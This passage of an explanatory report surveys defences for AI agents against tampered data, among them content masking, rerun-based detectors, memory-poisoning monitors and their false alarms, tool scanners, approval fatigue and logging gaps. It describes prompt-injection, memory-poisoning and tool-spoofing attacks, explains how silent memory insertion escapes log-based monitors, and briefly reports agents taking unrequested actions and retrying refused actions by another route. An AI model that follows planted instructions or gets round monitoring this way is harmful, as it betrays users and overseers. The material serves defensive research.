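False data can pass too, since a rating of 4.3 is a valid decimal number whether or not it is true. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent misinformation, but taking the median limits the influence of a few fabricated reviews. If five honest reviews of the chair have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, adding one fabricated review with a score of 10 raises the median only from 3 to 3.5, but adding six such reviews raises it to 10.

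### Masking parts of a web page

A browser agent has to see a page before it can click anything, and reviews usually appear next to the buttons. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, therefore hide only the untrusted parts. Before the agent sees the page, a program replaces each review or comment with a named placeholder. To get information from a review, the agent sends a quarantined model the placeholder's name, a question and the required type of answer. The quarantined model reads only that review and returns a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

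The main tests used 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a real platform for software projects, the agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because those tasks required names, email addresses or file contents. The agents recovered the lost utility when the quarantined model could also return text with the user's approval.

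In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4, planted instructions succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The test used only 12 attacks, which Nikolić and colleagues had strengthened because the original versions no longer worked on recent models.

The guarantee depends on labelling every untrusted element correctly. When the experimenters left only the element containing the planted instruction unmasked, the attack success rate rose to 6%. Ideally, the website's owner supplies the labels. Otherwise, a language model can infer them from the page's structure after a program has removed the text. According to the published figures, this method missed about 7% of the groups of untrusted elements on Booking.com, about 10% on GitLab and none on Reddit.

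An attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false answer of the right type. In one example, a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent can't read the masked project names, so it uses the quarantined model to check whether each one is "dotfiles" and opens the first match. An attacker could plant a project whose name causes the quarantined model to return a false match.

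Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates at once and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. A purchasing agent could do this when it searches for its usual supplier among masked marketplace listings. The check would reveal a false listing if the real one was also present, but not if the false listing appeared alone.

### Running the decision again

Another approach lets the agent read everything, then tests what its decision depended on. A program repeats the step with part of the context changed and compares the tool calls from the two runs. The second run must only propose tool calls, because a test that executed them could, for example, pay a supplier twice.

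*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent a second time on the same outside data, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the material and carry out any instructions in it. If a review tells the agent to email files to a stranger, the agent tries to send the email in both runs, and the match triggers an alarm. An ordinary chair order causes no alarm because the second run doesn't include the user's request for chairs. A false rating of 4.3 causes none either, because it contains no instruction to carry out.

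With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.06% to 0.24%, but benign utility fell from 80.41% to 68.04%. The false positive rate was 9.28%, or nine tasks, all of which asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source. Zhu and colleagues consider those requests a real risk rather than detection errors, but MELON would still block them for a user who wanted the tasks done. Of 66 attacks that MELON missed across three models, 73% worked through the agent's written answer, which MELON doesn't check.

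Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the suspect data instead of the request. When the agent proposes a sensitive action $Y$, a smaller model estimates how likely that action is with the full context $C$ and with one piece $X$ left out. The influence of $X$ is

$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

Suppose the probability of paying the account ending in 8841 is 0.9 with the full context, 0.3 without the employee's request and 0.001 without the email. Measured as the drop in the natural logarithm of the probability, the request's influence is 1.1 and the email's is 6.8. By default, CausalArmor intervenes when an outside text has more influence than the request. Another model cleans that text, the program hides the agent's earlier reasoning based on the original version, and the agent chooses again.

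CausalArmor's tests included 115 simulated retail tasks in which an attacker put instructions in the product catalogue and tailored them to the conversation. With Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%, while benign utility fell from 73.57% to 70.96%. Ordinary tasks took 1.38 times as long.

Removing one text at a time can miss influence that several texts share. If two fake reviews make the same claim about the chair, removing either one leaves the other, so neither appears to matter much. The paper acknowledges that attackers may split their material this way.

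*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the outside data but rewrites it for the second run so that it influences the model less. For example, a direct order to send a report becomes a neutral statement that the text contains this request. The program blocks any tool call that has no acceptable equivalent in the second run. None of the fixed attacks succeeded, but benign utility fell by about 3% and the program used twice as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. With Gemini 2.5, attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% for the other defences tested.

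*AgentSentry* (2026) can repeat a step in up to four ways, pairing the original or masked request with the original or cleaned tool response.

These methods mostly detect planted instructions, so they can miss false facts such as wrong bank details. CausalArmor's cleaning and AttriGuard's rewriting are both supposed to preserve facts, so the account number ending in 8841 would probably stay in the email and the agent would choose the same payment again. He and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which the user lets outside content fully determine the critical value, as in "pay the account on this invoice".

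Rerunning the agent without the email can show that the payment depends on it, but not whether the email is genuine, because removing a genuine email with new bank details would also change the payment. The account number has to be checked against the reference copy or confirmed by phone.

### Research without a reference

Suppose the employee instead asks the agent to find out which kind of chair is best for back pain. The firm needs this research because it has no approved answer, so it has nothing to compare the result with.

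Reference data may still be available for parts of the task. A separate copy of a citation index would have exposed the fake papers in the POTEMKIN experiments, because the original citation network didn't contain them. However, it would also flag a genuine paper published after the copy was made, and it can't show whether a listed paper's conclusions are correct.

Typed values are less helpful for research than for shopping. The agent needs to read how a study chose its patients and what it measured, and a score from 0 to 10 would leave out most of that. The bug-fixing agent's 23-point loss suggests that typed values can hurt performance on tasks that depend on details in the text.

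Rerunning the analysis with a different source left out each time may be more useful. If the recommendation changes when the agent leaves out one web page, the employee knows which page to read before buying 40 chairs. If it never changes, the evidence may be strong, or the same attacker may have written several of the pages.

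## False alarms and what they cost

The checks described so far can raise an alarm when nobody has tampered with the data, for example when a factory fire raises prices, a supplier changes banks, or an honest reviewer misquotes an average rating. Somebody then has to investigate, or the agent has to do without genuine data. The share of alarms that are false depends partly on the detector and partly on how rare tampering is.

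### How precision depends on the share of tampered data

Suppose a firm's agents read 10,000 tool responses and attackers have tampered with 1% of them. A detector catches 95% of the tampered responses and has a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 tampered responses and 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are true, so its precision is 16%.

In general, let $\pi$ be the share of responses that attackers have tampered with, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Then

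$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are true. If attackers tamper with only 0.1% of responses, the detector raises about 500 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so precision falls to about 2%.

Catching more of the tampering barely improves precision. A detector that flagged all 100 tampered responses would still have a precision of only 17%, because the 495 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate has to be about 1% when attackers tamper with 1% of the responses, and about 0.1% when they tamper with 0.1%.

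*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) discusses this fallacy in software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge a test by its accuracy alone and ignore how rare its target is. Axelsson imagined a small office network with 100,000 logged events a day and two intrusions a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would give about one false alarm a day, so even with perfect detection only two thirds of the alarms would be true. At 1 in 1,000, the network's only security officer would get 100 false alarms a day and at most two true ones. Axelsson acknowledged that these rates were assumptions. For AI agents, too, the share of tool responses that attackers tamper with is largely a guess.

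An alarm with a precision of 16% is still useful. It raises the probability of tampering from 1% to 16%, and only 5 of the 9,410 responses without an alarm are tampered. But these figures assume that the detector catches 95% of the tampering the firm faces, not just of the attacks in a benchmark.

Precision also tends to be much higher on benchmarks than it would be in use, because so many benchmark cases are attacks. The last column below shows what the precision of three systems from the previous sections would be at a firm where 1% of cases should cause an alarm, assuming their detection and false positive rates stayed the same.

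| System and test | Cases that should cause an alarm | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint, TaintBench | 50% | 92% | 11% |
| TraceAegis, clinic with false recommendations | 33% | 94% | 23% |
| DriftNet | 45% | 98% | 40% |

DriftNet gave most of its false alarms a score above 0.99, so an investigator can't easily use its scores to pick out the true alarms.

### Checking only what outsiders can write

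Provenance can improve precision without changing the detector. Suppose the firm's records show that outsiders can write to only 1,000 of the 10,000 responses. Suppose also that all 100 tampered responses are among these, so 10% of the group is tampered. If the firm runs the detector only on this group, it gets 95 true alarms and 45 false ones, for a precision of 68%. The same reasoning applies to individual fields, such as review texts and product tags.

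However, the detector can't find tampering in anything the firm has excluded. Suppose 20 of the 100 tampered responses come from sources the firm trusts, such as an accounting system that an intruder has entered. The detector never checks them. It catches 76 of the other 80, so its precision is a respectable 62%, but the firm now detects 76% of all tampering instead of 95%. The firm couldn't tell from the alarms that its detection rate had fallen. An attacker who learns which sources the firm excludes also has a good reason to target them.

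### A monitor's false alarms on ordinary work

In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) measured how often a memory-attack monitor flags ordinary sessions. The monitor looks for the sequence described earlier (a memory lookup followed by an email) and reads only the names, order and number of the tool calls.

The monitor caught about 98% of successful attacks. But Leong had originally compared them only with failed attacks, so the comparison did not show how often the monitor would flag ordinary work.

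Leong ran 4,160 sessions without any attack, 320 on each of 13 models. In each session, the agent had to email a status update to its team, and its memory contained up to five harmless facts, such as meeting times and deadlines. Half of the sessions required the agent to look in its memory first, and the other half left this optional. The monitor flagged 57.6% of the sessions with a required lookup and 24.7% of those with an optional one.

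The monitor flagged every session in which the agent retrieved a fact before sending an email, and no others. The attack follows this pattern, but so does normal work. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails it to the team makes the same calls in the same order as one that looks up the attacker's address and emails data there, and the monitor doesn't check who receives the email.

Models that checked their memory before acting caused the most false alarms. The monitor flagged 76 to 100% of ordinary sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models, and none with GPT-4.1, which sent its emails without looking anything up. But when GPT-4.1 had a memory tool that searched by meaning instead of by exact name, it checked its memory before emailing in 33 of 40 ordinary sessions. A firm that changes its agent's model or memory tool would therefore have to measure the false positive rate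 again.

If 1% of sessions are attacks, the monitor's precision is only 3.85% at the lower false-positive rate of 24.7%, or about 25 false alarms for every true one. At the higher rate of 57.6%, precision is 1.7%. If 0.1% of sessions are attacks, precision falls to 0.4% and 0.17%, respectively.

One remedy is to flag only emails to outside addresses. This raised no false alarms in the ordinary sessions because all of their emails went to colleagues. Leong then ran 200 sessions in which a legitimate task required an email to a client, supplier or auditor, and the agents sent 129 such emails. The recipient check flagged all 129, since every recipient was outside the firm. A check that also required a memory lookup before the email still flagged 58 (45%).

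An earlier version of the preprint recommended using the monitor as a first filter, followed by a recipient check. The later version withdraws that recommendation and doesn't offer a working alternative. Leong suggests checking an email's content or the purpose of the task, but didn't test either. The results come from one classifier with one threshold, so they don't rule out a better monitor based on the same logs.

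### Scanners for malicious tools

Whoever controls a tool's code can falsify everything the tool returns, so a firm may want to scan tools before it installs them. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested several scanners on 5,727 real tools in which they had hidden malicious code. To measure false positives, they also ran the scanners on 1,147 code repositories with ordinary tools. The table shows averages calculated from the published results for 13 kinds of malicious behaviour and 11 categories of ordinary tools.

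| Scanner | Malicious tools detected | Ordinary repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 0.3% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 37% | 0.6% |
| Semgrep | 43% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 37% | 36% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit | 86% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 92% | 66% |

VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, had no false positives but found only 4 of the 1,300 malicious tools in its sample. The Tencent and AntGroup scanners, both built for agent tools, often flagged 30 to 50% of the ordinary repositories in a category. On average, they flagged malicious and ordinary code about equally often, so an alarm from either is very weak evidence that code is malicious.

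Some of the ordinary tools might really have been malicious, so two of the researchers inspected 200 that the combined scanner had flagged. They found no explicit malicious behaviour.

Cisco's scanner has the best balance in the table, but it missed every tool that inserted false records into an agent's memory or knowledge base. That behaviour is the closest of the 13 to tampering with environmental data.

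Malicious tools also seem to be rare. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that 157 of 98,380 agent skills (add-ons for agents), or 0.16%, were confirmed malicious. At that rate, Cisco's scanner would have a precision of about 9%, and the combined scanner about 0.2%. These estimates are rough because the skills and the tools come from different collections and some malicious skills may have escaped detection.

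### Choosing a response to an alarm

A firm can respond to an alarm in four main ways. Each has a different cost when the alarm is false.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the flagged data | The agent lacks genuine information | The false data can't influence the agent |
| Add a warning | The agent may ignore genuine data | The agent may believe the false data anyway |
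| Block the action | A legitimate order fails or arrives late | The money stays in the firm's account |
| Ask a person | An employee loses a few minutes | The result depends on whether the employee notices the problem |

Removing one genuine review from a page of fifty hardly matters, but removing text that the task depends on can make the task impossible. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to follow a helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks it to log in first. Two filters, ProtectAI and PIGuard, couldn't distinguish these instructions from malicious ones, and benign utility fell to nearly zero. This is a severe test, because every task includes a helpful instruction that the agent needs in order to finish. But real checkout pages do ask people to log in, and a purchasing agent that never sees the request can't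 complete the purchase.

Removing too much data also gives attackers an opportunity. If a firm discards a chair's whole catalogue page because one review contains a planted command, a competitor can get the chair rejected by posting such a review. The firm can avoid this by removing only the review.

A false alarm does less harm if it only triggers a warning, because the agent keeps the data, but the wording matters. Warnings about a particular source worked well in Schlichtkrull's tests, while agents in the POTEMKIN experiments lost much of their benign utility when given a general instruction to scrutinise tool responses. A warning attached only to the flagged data is probably better than telling the agent to distrust everything.

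For actions, *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests considering how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. A program always blocks forbidden actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The purchasing agent could then read reviews and fill a shopping basket without interruption, while a flagged payment would wait for an employee. But a dangerous action that the program classifies as low-risk goes through unchecked.

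A simple calculation shows when an alarm about a payment is worth investigating. Suppose a phone call to the supplier costs the firm €10 of an employee's time, and a payment to a false account would lose the full €3,680. If the call always settles the question, it is worth making when

$$\text{precision} \times 3{,}680 > 10$$

This is true for any precision above about 0.3%, so even 2% precision would justify the call. But investigating all 590 alarms from the first example would take 98 hours at ten minutes each. The firm would have to reserve phone calls for alarms that affect payments and use removal or warnings for the rest.

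### How people handle approval requests

Asking a person works only if the person considers the question. Axelsson cited studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. He found no such experiments in computer security. He also repeated old advice that a burglar should break in during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

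More recently, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 participants without a professional software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

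The standing rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but they gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. About 60% of the unrequested actions in this group went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of those 148. The published difference implies that the group that decided on every action allowed fewer, but still about 40%.

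Fatigue alone doesn't explain this result, because the group with fewer approval requests approved more of the unrequested actions. The groups also differed in other ways, and people may be less careful in a simulated day than with their own money. The agent also produced the unrequested actions without any tampering. An approval request based on forged data would probably be harder to judge, since it can include a convincing reason for the action.

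*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often an approval request prevented damage.

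Uninformative requests seem to be common. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action may not contain the information needed to judge it. For example, a request to pay the account ending in 8841 looks routine unless it also shows the account number on file.

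The usual alternative to asking the user is to have a language model review actions automatically. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises this as a forced choice, because users may have little or no control over the reviewing model. In Yan's experiment, automatic review blocked about 54% of the unrequested actions (judging by the published differences), compared with about 60% when people decided on every action.

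*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that when software practitioners repeatedly approve an agent's requests, this may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working rather than growing trust. It recommends that each request show whether the user could undo the action, with a stronger warning or a second confirmation if not. These extra checks would apply to a bank transfer, for example, but not to adding chairs to a shopping basket.

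An agent may respond to a refusal by trying to do the same thing another way, as one practitioner found after refusing several requests. If an employee refuses a payment because the account number looks false, the program should block every payment to that account, not just the refused call.

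## Tampering that the checks cannot see

A firm that investigates every alarm can still lose money to tampering that never causes one. Suppose the firm buying chairs installs everything described so far, including provenance records, field contracts, baselines and a reference copy. The claim that this pipeline will detect tampering rests on four premises:

- The pipeline records every input.
- The records are honest.
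- Each source was sound when it produced the data, meaning that it was neither lying nor under an attacker's control.
- Tampered data differs from the baseline or the reference copy.

Even complete and accurate records can't reveal a change made before the source signed its data. To guard against such a change, the firm needs either a sound source or a comparison that exposes the false value. Either can make up for a failure of the other, but nothing makes up for a missing record, because the firm can't verify or compare data it doesn't know the agent received.

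### Memory that arrives without a tool call

The firm's log lists tool calls, but a model can receive data without making one. Some frameworks (the software that runs an agent) automatically search the agent's memory and insert the results into the context.

In the same preprint that measured a memory monitor's false alarms, Leong tested attacks that used a false rule or record in an agent's memory to make the agent send emails or documents to an attacker's address. In some tests, the agent could get the address only by calling a memory tool, which left an entry in the log. In others, the framework inserted the address without leaving a log entry.

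With the memory tool, the log showed a retrieval before the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks that qualified for the analysis. The attacks covered four models, two ways of searching memory, and both email and document sharing. Leong acknowledges that the earlier retrieval is almost a logical necessity, since the agent had no other way to learn the address.

The closest comparison of the two arrangements used GPT-4.1 and a version of MINJA, one of the attacks Gowda used to test MEMSAD. In this attack, the agent imitates a planted record of an earlier case that contains the attacker's address. The log recorded the agent retrieving the planted record in all 80 successful attacks with the memory tool, but in none of the 141 successful attacks where the framework inserted the record.

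The counts overstate the amount of independent evidence. The 289 attacks came from 87 distinct scenarios in eight groups of tests, and no group had enough scenarios to rule out a 10% exception rate by Leong's own criterion. The MINJA comparison listed 36 scenarios, but only 12 were distinct because one of the factors used to vary them had no effect. Attacks succeeded in both arrangements in only eight of those 12. If each scenario counts as one observation, the result of 0 of 141 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 30%.

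The prompts also differed, because only the version with the memory tool reminded the agent to search its past cases. Leong therefore calls the comparison directional. The preprint has one author, and no other laboratory has reproduced the result.

The zero means no logged call returned the planted record, though the log may still have contained other memory lookups. In another test, 12 of 40 successful attacks with silent delivery included a lookup of an unrelated fact before the email. A monitor that flags a lookup followed by an email would have caught those 12 by luck.

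Leong first thought that agents skipped the lookup because the rule was already in their context, but withdrew this explanation after a follow-up experiment. With the rule in context, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 each retrieved it in 108 of 108 sessions when the memory also contained it, and in 0 of 108 when the memory didn't. The prompts in both cases told the agent to consult its memory, so asking it to look more often wouldn't reveal silent delivery, and the framework has to record what it inserts.

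### Logging what the framework retrieves

Leong states the requirement as a condition on every path $\pi$ by which stored data can reach an action:

$$\forall \pi \;\; \exists\, r \in \pi : \; \mathrm{observable}(r) = 1$$

Each path must include at least one logged retrieval $r$. If a saved account number can reach the payment step through a memory tool, an inserted note or a cached summary, and only two of these routes are logged, the number can still arrive through the third without a log entry.

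OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, already has a format for such entries. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a "retrieval" entry that is separate from a tool call. This entry covers requests to a framework as well as to an AI service, so it can record silent insertion. Greptime (2026), a software vendor, dates the entry to version 1.40 of the conventions.

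The default entry is little help to an investigator because it records only the type of operation and, where applicable, the data source. It includes the search query and the list of retrieved documents only if the firm turns them on. Even then, the list needs to give only an identifier and a relevance score for each document, so the firm should add a hash of the text to show whether the document has changed.

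These details matter because a lookup can return the wrong data or none at all. The agent tried to retrieve a value in 15 of the 108 Gemini sessions in which the memory didn't contain the rule. In ten of them it retrieved only unrelated facts, and in four it requested entries that didn't exist. In the last one, it copied the attacker's address from its context into memory and then retrieved it. A log with only the names of the operations would show a memory lookup in all 15.

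The conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page directs readers to a new repository. TrueFoundry, another vendor, says the current conventions also cover memory operations but still have the status "Development".

A firm can also check for gaps without relying on each component to report its own retrievals. OpenTelemetry has an optional field for the complete message history sent to the model. A program can compare this history with the recorded inputs, and any text that matches none of them arrived by an unrecorded route. This check cannot detect stored memories that the company hosting the model adds on its own servers after the firm has logged the history.

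### Records that are false or misleading

An intruder who controls the program that writes the provenance records can write a false one and sign it with the firm's key. A hash chain wouldn't reveal this, because it protects a record only after the program has written it.

Wang and colleagues distinguish how a record was produced from how well it is protected against later changes. They found that none of the benchmarks they catalogued evaluates the complete chain of provenance, from the original source to the final action. There is therefore little evidence of how often a complete record is correct.

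The best defense against falsified logs is to keep two, on different machines with different administrators. For example, the agent's program could log each tool response while the firm's network gateway separately logs the same traffic. If an intruder falsifies one log, it will no longer match the other. However, the gateway can't log data that never crosses the network, such as a memory stored on the agent's own machine.

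Accurate log entries can also mislead. Models sometimes request several tool calls in one response, and the program runs them one after another. The log may then list a memory lookup before an email draft, although the model requested both before it received either result, so the lookup can't have influenced the draft.

Leong found that this could have happened in 140 of the 324 follow-up sessions with GPT-4.1, and withdrew an earlier statement that it hardly affected the counts. Recording which model response produced each tool call would remove the ambiguity.

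### Genuine sources with false data

A complete and accurate provenance record can trace data to a source that an attacker controls. In one documented case, a Nikon camera signed an AI-generated image, giving false content genuine provenance.

Attackers can compromise a website's tools in a similar way. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines WebMCP, a new protocol through which websites offer tools directly to visiting agents. Many web pages load scripts from other companies, such as advertising networks. The researchers assumed that an attacker had compromised one of these scripts and used it to replace a genuine site's tool with a malicious one of the same name. One of their four simulated tasks was an online checkout, in which the agent opened the shopping cart, applied a coupon and paid.

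When a malicious tool registered under a genuine tool's name before the genuine one could, agents running GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash called it and sent it task data in every run. But the agents completed only 17% of the tasks, because the malicious tool usually stalled the work at the first step, which a user would probably notice. Another version of the attack left the genuine tools in place and added a malicious one, with instructions in its description to call it as part of the workflow. This attack succeeded in 59% of runs on average, while the agents completed 81% of the tasks.

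In this laboratory test, the malicious tools stole data instead of returning false values, but a tool in the same position could also return a false price. The firm's record would still show the right website, the right tool name, an encrypted connection and a matching hash.

Lee and colleagues recommend tying each tool's identity to its origin and logging when tools are registered and called. This would let the firm see that the checkout tool came from an advertising script. The measures would not help if an attacker had taken over the website's own server, because the false tool would then have the correct origin. The remaining defence is to compare the tool's answers with another source or the reference copy.

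If the price feed's provider later announces that an intruder altered its prices for nine days in June, the firm should treat all data from those days as untrusted, even though the signatures are still valid. The firm can use its own provenance records to find which orders relied on that data.

### Sources with no history

A new source may have neither a baseline nor an entry in the reference copy to compare its data with. If the firm learns a baseline from the source itself, an attacker who controls the source from its first day also controls the baseline.

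Suppose a new price feed for chairs reports an average of €95 over a month, with a standard deviation of €2, while comparable chairs cost €85. A test that uses that month as its baseline, with a threshold of three standard deviations, accepts prices from €89 to €101. It therefore passes the false prices and would flag the true price if the feed began reporting it.

The firm can avoid this mistake by comparing the new feed with established ones before relying on it. It can also compare a new supplier's prices with those of similar suppliers and keep the first order small. These measures limit the loss, but they apply equally to honest and fraudulent newcomers. The comparisons also require similar sources, which may not exist for an invented chair brand.

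### Several sources changed together

An attacker who can alter several sources can make them agree, as with the power-grid meters and the fake papers in the POTEMKIN experiments. In the chair order, an attacker could raise the price both in the feed and on the comparison site the agent checks it against. The two prices would match, and if both rose slowly, neither would stand out from its own history.

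The best reply is to make it hard for the attacker to know which sources to change. Suppose ten independent companies report chair prices and an attacker controls three of them. If the firm always uses the same two, the attacker can make sure that those two are among the three. If the firm instead picks two at random for each order, the chance that the attacker controls both is

$$\frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2}{9} \approx 6.7\%$$

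In other cases, at least one price has not been tampered with, and comparing the two will reveal a large enough difference. But random selection only helps when there are many independent sources, and the firm may not have them.

### Why layers don't simply multiply

Since every check can miss something, the natural response is to use several. But as with the web page and its screenshot, multiplying the miss rates of two checks is correct only if their failures are independent. In general,

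$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses})$$

The last term is the share of check A's misses that check B also misses. It can be very different from B's overall miss rate. The table shows the effect for two checks that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 1% |
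| 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 100% (the failures coincide) | 10% |

Checks that rely on the same evidence tend to fail together. Leong examined two rules that read the same tool log. One flagged a memory lookup before an email, and the other flagged a memory save before an email. The save rule caught 24 of 28 successful attacks that the lookup rule missed, but it also flagged two thirds of ordinary emails in a separate test.

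In another set of 53 successful attacks, the framework inserted the false rule and the agent had no memory tools. Both detection rules missed all 53 because the log could not contain a lookup or a save. Adding the save rule helped a great deal in the earlier set but not at all in this one, so an average across the two would be misleading.

Adding more checks doesn't solve this problem. Five independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss one in 100,000. But if 5% of attacks are invisible to all five, for example because they use an unrecorded input, together the checks miss at least 5%. An attacker who discovers this gap can use it every time, and the checks will then miss nearly all of that attacker's attempts.

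Extra layers can also add false alarms. If two checks each flag 5% of untampered cases and their errors are independent, together they will flag almost 10%. A new check is therefore most valuable when it uses evidence that the existing ones don't. For example, a second model reading the same email adds less than a phone call to the supplier. A firm can measure how much a check adds by running all its checks on the same set of attacks, with and without the new one, and counting how many attacks get past every check.

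### A coverage table for the purchasing agent

A table of input channels and checks describes coverage better than a single figure such as "the pipeline detects 95% of tampering", which doesn't state which inputs or kinds of tampering were tested. The table below assumes that the firm hashes each recorded input on arrival, screens recorded text with field contracts, compares prices and ratings with a baseline, and keeps suppliers' bank details in a reference copy. "Yes" means that the check can reveal some tampering in that channel, not all of it.

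| Input channel | Hash on arrival | Field contract | Baseline | Reference copy | Example of false data that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue page | Yes | Yes | Price only | No | "Solid oak" for a plywood chair |
| Product photographs | Yes | No | No | No | A picture that the seller altered before uploading it |
| Customer reviews | Yes | Yes | Average rating only | No | A fabricated review in ordinary language |
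| Price feed | Yes | Format only | Yes | No | €94 when the true price is €90 |
| Emailed invoice | Yes | Yes | Price only | Account number | A small charge for a delivery that never took place |
| Memory fetched by a tool call | Yes | Yes | No | Account number | A note that wrongly calls the supplier reliable |
| Memory inserted by the framework | No | No | No | Account number | The same note, with no record of its arrival |

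The last row shows a correlated failure. The hash, the field contract and the baseline all depend on recorded inputs, so one missing record disables all three. If the firm logs the framework's retrievals and sends them through the same checks, this row will match the one above it.

The payment tool still checks the account number in that row against the reference copy, however the number reached the agent, but this protects only the account number.

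Product photographs are the least protected of the recorded inputs because they have only a hash. The firm could hide them from the agent and have an employee look at the photographs before a large order.

The firm should support each "Yes" in the table with a test, and record the date, the number of attacks and the share detected. It can test each channel by planting harmless false data, such as a marked note in the agent's memory, and checking which alarms go off. It should repeat the tests whenever it changes the model, the framework or a tool, because an update can open a channel that the table doesn't list.
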